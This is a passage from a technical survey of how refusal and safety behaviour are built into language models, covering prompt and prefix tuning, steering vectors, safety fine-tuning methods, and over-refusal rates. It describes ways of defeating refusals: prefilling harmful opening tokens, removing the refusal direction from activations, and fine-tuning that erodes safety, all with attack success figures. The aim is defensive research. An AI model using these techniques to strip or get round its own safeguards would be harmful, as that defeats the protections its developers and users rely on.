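But their theory also shows that a single learned vector can make a specially constructed transformer produce any chosen sequence of tokens, by serving as a lookup table. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that there is a transformer that a prompt can make approximate any function in a very broad class, but that for a given single layer there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. The positive results depend on choosing the transformer, while someone adding a safeguard usually has to work with an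 existing one. Even in an existing model, a learned vector can produce more continuations than a one-token prompt can. Prompting LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary gave 24,426 different continuations, while Petrov and colleagues found at least 46,812 by adjusting one learned vector instead.

The main dispute is whether this argument holds for models with many layers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept it for shallow models but reject it as an explanation of what happens in large ones. A prefix in the first layer changes that layer's output, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from that output. Attention among the user's tokens can therefore change from the second layer onwards. The researchers compared attention maps from the last layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and found that a prefix had altered them considerably, although they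 looked at only one example from each of two datasets.

This is consistent with the theorem, which holds the layer's inputs fixed. But the sorting experiment is a poor guide to deep models, because a model with a single attention layer has no later attention for the prefix to influence. In a deep model, training has to produce a new attention pattern indirectly, by using the prefix to change the inputs to later layers, and the theorem doesn't establish how often this will succeed.

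Wang and colleagues instead blame the competition between prefix and request inside the softmax. The total $Z$ grows with the length of the request. If a prefix gets half of the attention when the request has 100 tokens, and each further token adds about as much to $Z$ as the earlier ones, its share falls to about 9% at 1,000 tokens. A longer prefix can restore that share, but it leaves less attention for the request. Their tests used one training example per category. On a date-reasoning task, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 21.3% with a 32-vector prefix and 67.4% with LoRA.

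A prefix did much better in *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026), which trained prefixes of up to 1,024 vectors on worked solutions to reasoning problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 41.92% with a prefix, higher than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. On competition mathematics, the prefix did not improve on the original model. The large difference from the earlier result is probably due more to the prefix length and the amount of training data than to a property that all prefixes share.

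Gupta and colleagues also proved that a prefix can be more expressive than LoRA. They counted how many directions each method can add to a layer's value vectors beyond those the request already produces. A LoRA update of rank $r$ to the value matrix can add at most $\min(t, r)$, where $t$ is the number of independent directions in the layer's input. A prefix of $m$ vectors can add up to $m$. If the layer has enough unused directions, the prefix can therefore add more than LoRA whenever $m > \min(t, r)$. This inequality often holds, because prefixes often have hundreds of vectors and LoRA ranks are usually between 4 and 128.

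The two theorems are compatible because Gupta and colleagues count the directions available for one fixed request, while Petrov and colleagues ask whether the head can attend to different parts of the request. The number of directions is unlikely to limit safety behaviour, since one was enough to produce refusal in the two-coordinate example. Getting the right amount of push for each request is harder, and depends on whether the model's queries already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

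### A prefix as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the limits of prefixes without referring to attention. During pretraining, a model sees text from many kinds of source. To predict the next token well, it has to work out which kind of source it is reading. A good predictor would do this by Bayes' rule:

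$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, meaning one kind of source, and $s$ is the text so far. On this account, a prefix is evidence about which task the model faces, so it can raise the probability of a familiar task but not of one that pretraining ruled out.

The researchers tested this with coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible predictions exactly. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, choosing a random bias for the coin in each sequence. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

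They then sought optimal predictions for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six learned vectors at the embedding layer were enough to produce them. None of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips could, because the formula gives a prediction of 12.5% if the six flips include no heads and 25% if they include one.

The harder target was a mixture. Each sequence came from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal chances, so the ideal prediction starts at 50% and soon moves close to 20% or 80%. No prefix achieved this, and lengthening the prefix from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both succeeded. The Bayesian account predicts the prefixes' failure. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the network's posterior over the coin's bias $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^k(1-\tau)^{n-k}$, which has one peak. More flips can narrow or move that peak, but they can't split it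 into two, one for each coin.

Learned vectors aren't real coin flips, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them. They can also do more than select a familiar task. In another experiment, a learned prefix let even an untrained transformer predict the two-coin mixture fairly well, although not optimally. The networks were also tiny, with one attention layer. The theory is therefore better treated as a reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar tasks than as a firm limit for large models.

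Refusal is probably a familiar task for a pretrained model. Pretraining text contains many examples of people declining to help with things they consider wrong, often alongside the request, so a prefix may only have to make that pattern more likely. The theory predicts that a prefix will have more difficulty with a distinction that is absent from that text. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the largest models, because the range of tasks in their pretraining data is unknown.

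### How many numbers each change takes

A layer with a 4096 by 4096 matrix is typical of models with about 7 billion weights. For that size, the counts are:

| Change | Numbers to train | Compared with the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full change to the matrix | 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Rank-8 LoRA update | 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 | 0.39% |
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 0.02% |
| 50-vector prefix, keys and values in one layer | 2 × 50 × 4096 = 409,600 | 2.4% |
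| 50 vectors at the embedding layer only | 50 × 4096 = 204,800 | 1.2% |

If the layer has a bias, full fine-tuning can change another 4,096 numbers. The counts in the prefix rows are for keys and values as wide as the residual stream. Models that share keys and values between heads need fewer numbers.

The total for a whole model depends on how many layers the method is applied to. In a model with 32 layers, the prefix needs 13.1 million numbers. The embedding-layer version needs only 204,800, because Lester and colleagues place their vectors only at the input. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* gives a total of 4.19 million for rank-8 LoRA on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which matches two adapted matrices in each of 32 layers.

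A higher count doesn't mean a method can do more. The 50-vector prefix has about six times as many numbers per layer as the rank-8 update, yet only the update can change how a head in the same layer divides its attention between two words. Petrov and colleagues found that fine-tuning could learn a new task that a prefix couldn't, even with the same number of trained parameters.

### What happens as the change gets stronger

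The multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ can be used to strengthen any of the changes in the unified equation and observe the effect. *Why Steering Works* reports this experiment on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers changed one layer in each model, using a full update to one matrix, a LoRA update to the same matrix or a steering vector. They targeted psychopathic personality traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

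For each question $q$, they had a pair of answers, $A_p$ showing the target behaviour and $A_n$ showing its opposite. They measured the model's preference between the two as

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}$$

and its utility, meaning its tendency to give a sensible answer of either kind, as

$$\text{utility} = \log \frac{S}{1 - S}$$

where $S$ is the combined probability of the two answers.

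All three kinds of change produced similar curves. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the change got stronger in either direction, before settling at a lower level. Past a certain strength, increasing it further adds little of the wanted behaviour and makes the output worse.

The proposed explanation is that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and later layers have learned to handle only that region. A small push along the right direction changes the behaviour and stays inside it. A large push leaves it, so the later layers produce worse text. The researchers express this with a function $D(m)$ that shrinks as the activations move away from the region:

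$$\text{preference} \approx (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + c, \qquad \text{utility} \approx \beta' D(m) + c'$$

Here $m$ is the strength and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Most of the fits explained more than 95% of the variation. However, $D(m)$ alone has three adjustable constants for positive strengths and three more for negative ones, and a curve that flexible could fit well even if the explanation were wrong.

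The utility measure counts only two prepared answers, so measured utility falls if the model comes to prefer a third, equally sensible answer. The result is therefore better evidence that strong changes move a model away from its usual answers than that they make its answers useless. However, the researchers also describe incoherent text as a common side effect of changes that are too strong.

In a separate comparison of final performance, trained constant vectors did nearly as well as weight changes and LoRA on a task that suited them. On the psychopathy questions, unmodified Gemma chose the target answer 50% of the time. Weight changes and LoRA raised this to 99–100%, and trained vectors raised it to 97–99%. A vector computed without training, as the difference between average activations, reached only 53%. How a vector is found can therefore matter more than whether the change is a vector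 or a matrix.

These behaviours are easier to produce than selective refusal because the model had to shift in the same direction on every question, which a constant vector can do. A safeguard has to change responses to harmful requests without changing responses to similar harmless ones. Steering only some inputs can avoid this problem, but it requires a way to select them. *Why Steering Works* lists safety-critical content among the things it leaves largely unexplored, so the near-tie between vectors and weights shouldn't be assumed to hold for refusal.

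### Moving a behaviour from one place to another

Weights and adapters can sometimes hold exactly the same change. To merge a LoRA adapter, an operator replaces $W$ with $W + BA$. Apart from rounding, the merged model computes the same outputs as the original model with the adapter attached, and it no longer needs the adapter file. Anyone with a copy of $B$ and $A$ can undo the merge by subtracting $BA$. An adapter can reproduce full fine-tuning exactly only if the difference between the old and new weights has a low enough rank. Otherwise the adapter is an approximation.

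An operator can also write a constant steering vector into a bias, replacing $b$ with $b + mv$. This gives exactly the same result if the software was adding the vector at the same strength for every token. Some model families, including Llama, have no biases in the relevant layers, so the operator has to change the model's definition as well as its weights. If the software adds the vector only when a request looks suspicious, a bias can't replace it, because a bias applies to every request.

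An operator can convert a text prompt exactly into a prefix by running it through the model once, storing the keys and values that each layer computes, and supplying them directly from then on. Gupta and colleagues can start training from such a prefix and then adjust its keys and values.

Prefixes are harder to turn into weights. The share $a$ depends on the query and on everything else in the context, so no fixed $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ will generally reproduce the prefix's effect on every request. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* instead replaces the prefix with a trained matrix outside the softmax, which acts on each query and adds its result to the head's output. This ends the competition for attention, and accuracy on the date-reasoning task rose from 21.3% to 71.2%. The new module behaves more like an adapter and does not exactly reproduce the old prefix.

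Distillation is the general method for cases with no exact conversion. A model with a safety prompt or steering vector acts as the teacher, and a copy without it learns to give the same probabilities:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over training requests $x$, $\theta$ is the copy's weights, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If training succeeds, the copy refuses without the prompt or the vector. But the formula only measures agreement on the kinds of request used in training, so the copy may answer a disguised request differently from the teacher if it is unlike any of them. The copy also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the steering vector made the teacher refuse harmless requests, the copy will refuse them too.

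Behaviour can also be moved from the weights into changes to the activations. Adila and colleagues define an ideal activation change as the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, $h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}}$. Adding this difference at a layer exactly reproduces the fine-tuned activations there. Computing it requires running the fine-tuned model too, which makes it impractical as a safeguard, but a small trained function can approximate it. Such functions, applied after each block, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. Their output varies with the activations, so this result doesn't show that a single constant vector could replace fine-tuning.

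An exact conversion, such as merging an adapter into the weights, moves a behaviour without changing any output probability. Someone who can only send text therefore faces the same model before and after the merge, and any jailbreak should have the same attack success rate. The merge does change the access someone needs to remove the behaviour. An operator can unload a separate adapter, but once it is merged, removing it takes the original weights, a copy of the update or further training.

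The form of a change and its location have different consequences, and an exact conversion alters where the change is stored but not its form. A rank-8 adapter merged into the weights is still a rank-8 change, and a refusal steering vector stored as a bias still pushes harmless requests towards refusal as strongly as harmful ones.

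## Safety trained into the weights after pretraining

Changing a model's weights can in principle make it refuse harmful requests and still answer similar harmless ones, but whether it does depends on the training. Developers mostly use supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, often one after another. In each case, they define a score for the model's behaviour, and software changes the weights in many small steps to improve it. The gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, determines the direction of each step.

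### Three ways to train a refusal

For supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful requests and pair each with a refusal. Training then lowers the loss, which Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write for a request $x$ and a refusal $r$ as

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(r_{t+1} \mid x, r_{\le t})$$

averaged over the examples, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. At each position the model gets the request and the refusal so far, and training raises the probability of the refusal's next token. Developers mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that saw only refusals would tend to refuse everything.

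Preference optimisation also shows the model what not to write. Each example has a request, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$. A widely used version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

again averaged over the examples. The first fraction is the refusal's probability now, divided by its probability before training. The second is the same ratio for the harmful answer. The loss falls as the refusal gains on the harmful answer. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so an example has little further effect once the gap is wide, and $\beta$ sets how soon that happens.

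At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the refusal's probability and halves the harmful answer's, the bracket becomes $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the harmful answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

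In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, applied this to reasoning models. They first fine-tuned each model on 100 examples of safe reasoning, then discarded prompts it already handled well, since these would teach it almost nothing. For each remaining harmful prompt, the model wrote several responses and GPT-4o scored them:

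$$R = R_{\text{checks for harm}} + R_{\text{harmless}} + R_{\text{consistent}} + R_{\text{useful}}$$

The four terms reward reasoning that assesses the request, harmless content throughout, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and a refusal that offers safe advice. The training algorithm makes responses more likely when they score above the average for the same prompt. The reward for harmless content mattered most. Without it, the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT prompts from a model with 7 billion weights fell from 99.6% to 78.2%.

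Rewarding only safety also encourages over-refusal. Safety training raised the 7-billion-weight model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.7% to 47.7% across three test sets. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded helpful answers to them, the rate fell to 22.3%, but safety also fell by about three points.

### The methods compared on the same models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three base models (models without post-training). The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the second added written reasoning to justify each safety decision, and the third was ORPO, which is related to DPO but doesn't compare the model being trained with the starting model. They used a guard model to identify harmful responses and searched for stock phrases to count refusals of harmless requests.

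| Model and measure | Before | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: ASR, StrongREJECT | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: ASR, WildJailbreak | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal, XSTest | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B: ASR, StrongREJECT | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B: ASR, WildJailbreak | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
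| Gemma-2-9B: over-refusal, XSTest | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B: ASR, StrongREJECT | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B: ASR, WildJailbreak | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B: over-refusal, XSTest | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Plain supervised fine-tuning did worst on nearly every row. It left all three models vulnerable to disguised requests and still made them refuse between a third and two thirds of the harmless ones. ORPO resisted attacks best, while training on reasoning led to less over-refusal in two of the three models. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, but ORPO, which needs pairs of responses, used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so some of its advantage may come from the data.

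### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests in their test. They also compared its next-token probabilities over the text of harmful answers with those of the model before post-training. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

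Fixing the first words of a response changed how often the rest was harmful. The Llama 2 model without post-training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. This fell to 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. When the response already contained ten tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued harmfully in 51.5% of cases. An attacker needs control over the start of the response to do this. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, and some providers' interfaces have offered it.

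Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. They trace it to the training data, because people who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by complying and then stop. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces bad openings for a grader to penalise.

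Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02 and a later word in a stock phrase has 0.95. The gradient is then about 20 times as large at the first word, so nearly all the learning happens there. Their theorem assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but in the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities of later tokens rose to only about 0.5, which would leave the gradient at half its maximum. The predictability of later tokens can therefore explain some of the concentration at the start, but not all of it.

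### Layers, neurons and directions

Trained refusal is also concentrated inside the network. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, discovered the refusal direction by running models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the residual-stream activations for each set and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

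This gave one candidate direction for each layer at each of the last few token positions, and they kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on other behaviour. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights, removing this direction from the activations largely stopped refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one asking for the benefits of yoga.

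Removing the direction requires access to the activations or weights. On 159 harmful requests, removing it raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. After the same change, the rate for Llama-2 7B was 79.9% without the model's standard system prompt but 22.6% with it, so that model's refusals did not depend on a single direction alone.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two findings from 2025 that complicate this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal and that form multidimensional cones. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reported distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as safety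 refusals and refusals of unclear requests, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The 2024 finding still shows how easily one vector can control refusal, but it no longer looks like a full account of how models represent refusal.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that produce a refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite work that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and other work that attributed over 90% of the effect to about 5% of neurons. In their own experiments, they used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how far the output moves towards or away from refusal.

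Training method and architecture both affect where refusal ends up. In Llama, the component with the strongest effect after plain fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (score −0.33). After training on reasoning, it was a feed-forward block in layer 31, which favoured refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly, with scores between +0.24 and +0.47. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated whatever the method. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training on reasoning.

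Nguyen, Dras and Naseem conclude that no method they tried combined refusal spread over many components, unharmed general ability, and behaviour that small targeted edits could correct. Their classification of borderline prompts was somewhat unstable. Between two runs of one model, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance, so small differences between components may be noise.

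### Repetitive refusals and a concentrated direction

Refusals to many unrelated requests might share a few directions because they use the same few words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested this idea on OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion weights whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The model had no working refusal direction before post-training but had one after supervised fine-tuning.

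The argument starts from the gradient at the first token of a refusal. For example $i$, the gradient with respect to the final-layer activations is

$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i$$

where $w_{r_i}$ is the output vector of the refusal's first token and $W p_i$ is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Training moves the activations against the gradient, and so towards $w_{r_i}$. If every refusal begins with "I", this pull is the same for every request.

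Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, the sum of a set of vectors' squared lengths divided by the sum of their squared components along the strongest direction. It is 1 when all the vectors lie along one line. If each distinct first token in a set of refusals is treated as a separate direction, the stable rank is $1/f_{\max}$, where $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all the refusals begin with the same token and 16 if they divide evenly among sixteen first tokens. In OLMo 2, activations on 60 harmful prompts, measured relative to the average activation on harmless prompts, had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

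In the main test, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the time, which kept refusal rates before the intervention similar. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer of their refusals.

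This is good evidence that the wording of refusals affects how concentrated refusal becomes, since the questions were the same in every condition. It is weaker evidence that varied refusals would work as a defence, because the model was small, the refused questions were harmless, and the experiments did not cover an attacker who removes several directions. Labunets also doubts that varied refusals would be enough on their own.

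### Why harmless training can erode refusals

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support conversations uses the same supervised loss as before, but sums it only over those conversations. The conversations contain no harmful requests, so a weight change that weakens refusals does not increase the loss. The original safety training has ended and no longer counteracts such changes.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how quickly fine-tuning can undo safety training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on 256 examples, which brought its attack success rate to 0%. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the rate rose to 85.7%. In a version given about 10,000 safety examples, it reached 59.6%. The 256-example version also lost 14 points on MMLU, a general knowledge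 test, so the fine-tuning damaged more than its refusals. In a Qwen model, the same procedure raised the attack success rate from 0% to 72.4% but lowered the MMLU score by only 3 points, which is clearer evidence that refusals can erode much faster than knowledge.

Shallow safety training helps explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals so quickly. If refusal depends on a few opening tokens, training on examples that open with a direct answer only has to shift those tokens. Qi and colleagues tracked how a model changed during an attack that fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. The largest changes came at the start of the response, and six update steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

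Guo and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. They also measured sharpness, which is how much the probability of the right output changes under the most influential small weight change. In the last layer's feed-forward output matrix, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions, so small further updates there could disturb refusals far more than knowledge.

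They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the path from recognising harm to refusing, but leaves recognition mostly intact. Their stronger evidence is that ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0%. Two other results support the conclusion less well. Copying the final-layer state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but almost nothing in the network comes after that layer, so a figure close to 100% was nearly guaranteed. Starting the response with a refusal phrase cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1%, but Qi and colleagues got a similar result from a model without any safety training.

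Another possible cause is that training on some harmless examples moves the weights in directions that conflict directly with safety. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples with the least such conflict, and the attack success rate for the 256-example version was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for a random 100. A second selection method gave less consistent results. Filtering can therefore reduce the damage without preventing it. One reason, according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), is that even if the first updates don't affect safety, each one changes the gradient for the next, and the curvature of the loss can turn later updates towards directions that matter for refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another explanation, "elasticity", in which a model drifts back towards its pretraining because that involved far more data.

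How much fine-tuning erodes safety also depends on the model and the task. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversation summaries, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate reached only 3.3% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. For a Gemma model, the rate hardly changed with either task.

### Protecting the opening tokens

If fine-tuning erodes safety starting with the first tokens of a response, a provider can try to limit how much the model's predictions for those tokens change. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to penalise movement away from the original model, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. On the summarisation task, this kept the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 at 3.2%, and summaries scored 50.1 for quality, compared with 51.7 after ordinary fine-tuning.

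*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect by editing the training data. It adds a line to each training question stating that the answer will begin with a stock phrase, such as "Let's solve this problem," and puts that phrase at the start of the answer. Because the question already contains this opening, the model predicts it easily, the loss on it is small, and training barely changes how responses begin. Users don't need to include the line in their questions after training. Another version gives the first six tokens of the real answer instead of a stock phrase.

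Liu and colleagues tested both on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Averaged over training on mathematics and on summarisation, the results were:

| Model | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.4% | 90.3% | 25.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.9% | 38.8% | 47.8 |
| Qi and colleagues' changed loss | 84.3% | 43.2% | 42.8 |
| LookAhead, real opening | 96.7% | 55.0% | 44.7 |
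| LookAhead, stock phrase | 98.0% | 59.6% | 46.2 |

The stock phrase kept nearly all the safety on plain requests and most of the gain on the task, and increased computing time by 2.6%. Under jailbreaks, the safety score still fell by about 31 points from the original 90. The comparison with the changed loss is also uncertain. On summarisation, Liu and colleagues found that models trained with that method gave unsafe answers to about 30% of plain harmful requests, whereas the paper that introduced it reported 3.2% for the same model and test set. This gap suggests that training settings matter at least as much as the choice of remedy.

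Stock opening phrases in the training data can also help during safety training. Developers usually delete these phrases, but Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, found that their tokens have a higher loss than average and so can cause larger updates. One 8-billion-weight model trained with the phrases scored 66% for safety on WildJailbreak, compared with 60% without them, but a 1.5-billion-weight model did not improve on that test.

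### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at other work. Sun and colleagues define this safety tax, for reasoning, as

$$T = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

where $J$ is average performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is the weights before safety training and $\theta$ is the weights after it.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 safety examples. The model's share of harmful answers had risen from 16.7% to 60.4% after its reasoning training. Fine-tuning on examples with a short fixed thought and a direct refusal cut this to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Examples with longer reasoning, from the SafeChain dataset, had a smaller effect on both, with 30.8% harmful answers and 56.3% accuracy.

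The short examples may have taught the model to stop thinking as well as to refuse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a broader explanation: people or other models write the safety data, so training on it pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. Rewriting the short-refusal data in the model's own style raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary fine-tuning while maintaining safety.

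Sun and colleagues instead adjust each training step. They compute one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_s = (1, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$. The correction guarantees that very small safety updates do not harm the reasoning objective, but real steps are larger and can still do some harm.

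On the 7-billion-weight model, the full method raised safe responses to WildJailbreak from 53.2% to 98.4%, while average performance on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The correction explains only part of why the drop was so small. Without it, scores were about 2.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on one coding test. Even standard reinforcement learning with a single safety reward reduced average performance by less than 4 points, so much of the loss that Huang and colleagues measured probably came from their training data and method. Training refusal into an adapter can also limit the loss.

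*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. Given the newer results, "inevitably" is too strong for reasoning scores. Over-refusal is a separate problem and has been harder to remove, as the 22.3% figure from Sun and colleagues' own tests shows.

### Making refusal deeper

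Critics of post-training describe its safety as superficial, and the evidence on opening tokens supports them for the models of 2024. But Qi and colleagues also showed that the shallowness came from the training examples. They wrote 256 examples in which a response starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Training on these, the model learns to raise

$$\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

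which is the log-probability of the refusal $r$ after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer $h$. Half of the time $k$ was zero, as in ordinary refusal training. After this training, supplying ten harmful tokens succeeded 2.9% of the time, down from 51.5%, and supplying forty succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. An attack that optimises the wording of the request still succeeded 19.0% of the time on one test set, down from 65.6%. In a comparison of general answer quality, the model's win rate slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

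Later work used other methods to extend the effect of safety training deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages and measured how much it lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for the baseline and 9.0 for the staged version, equivalent to typical reductions in probability of about 27-fold and 8,000-fold.

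*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The effect of training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. Training also made the text after the decision safer, but overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so the reply still depends heavily on that one step. Sun and colleagues scored whether reasoning models dealt correctly with the risk in their written reasoning. Their training raised that score from 24.6% to 77.9% in the 7-billion-weight model.

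The model also seems to already contain the information needed to refuse partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers with the marker that normally opens the model's turn and examined the activations at that marker. These activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on, even though the model had not stopped writing.

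Extending safety training deeper into the response gives only limited protection against changes to the weights. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings. It lost less safety under benign fine-tuning than the original model did, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

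## Safety built in during pretraining

Because later fine-tuning can weaken refusals learned in post-training, some developers also intervene during pretraining. Most of these methods change the training text but not the objective, so the model still learns by predicting the next token.

| Method | What developers do | What they aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Delete documents or tokens about a dangerous subject | Ignorance |
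| Suppression | Periodically train the model to predict the deleted text worse | Ignorance |
| Rewriting | Replace unsafe text with a version that explains the danger | Disposition |
| Refusal dialogues | Add conversations in which someone declines a harmful request | Disposition |
| Harmfulness tags | Insert a marker into unsafe text | Disposition |
| Safety reflections | Insert a safety verdict after each stretch of text | Disposition |
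| Text about AI | Add stories and articles in which AI systems behave well | Disposition |

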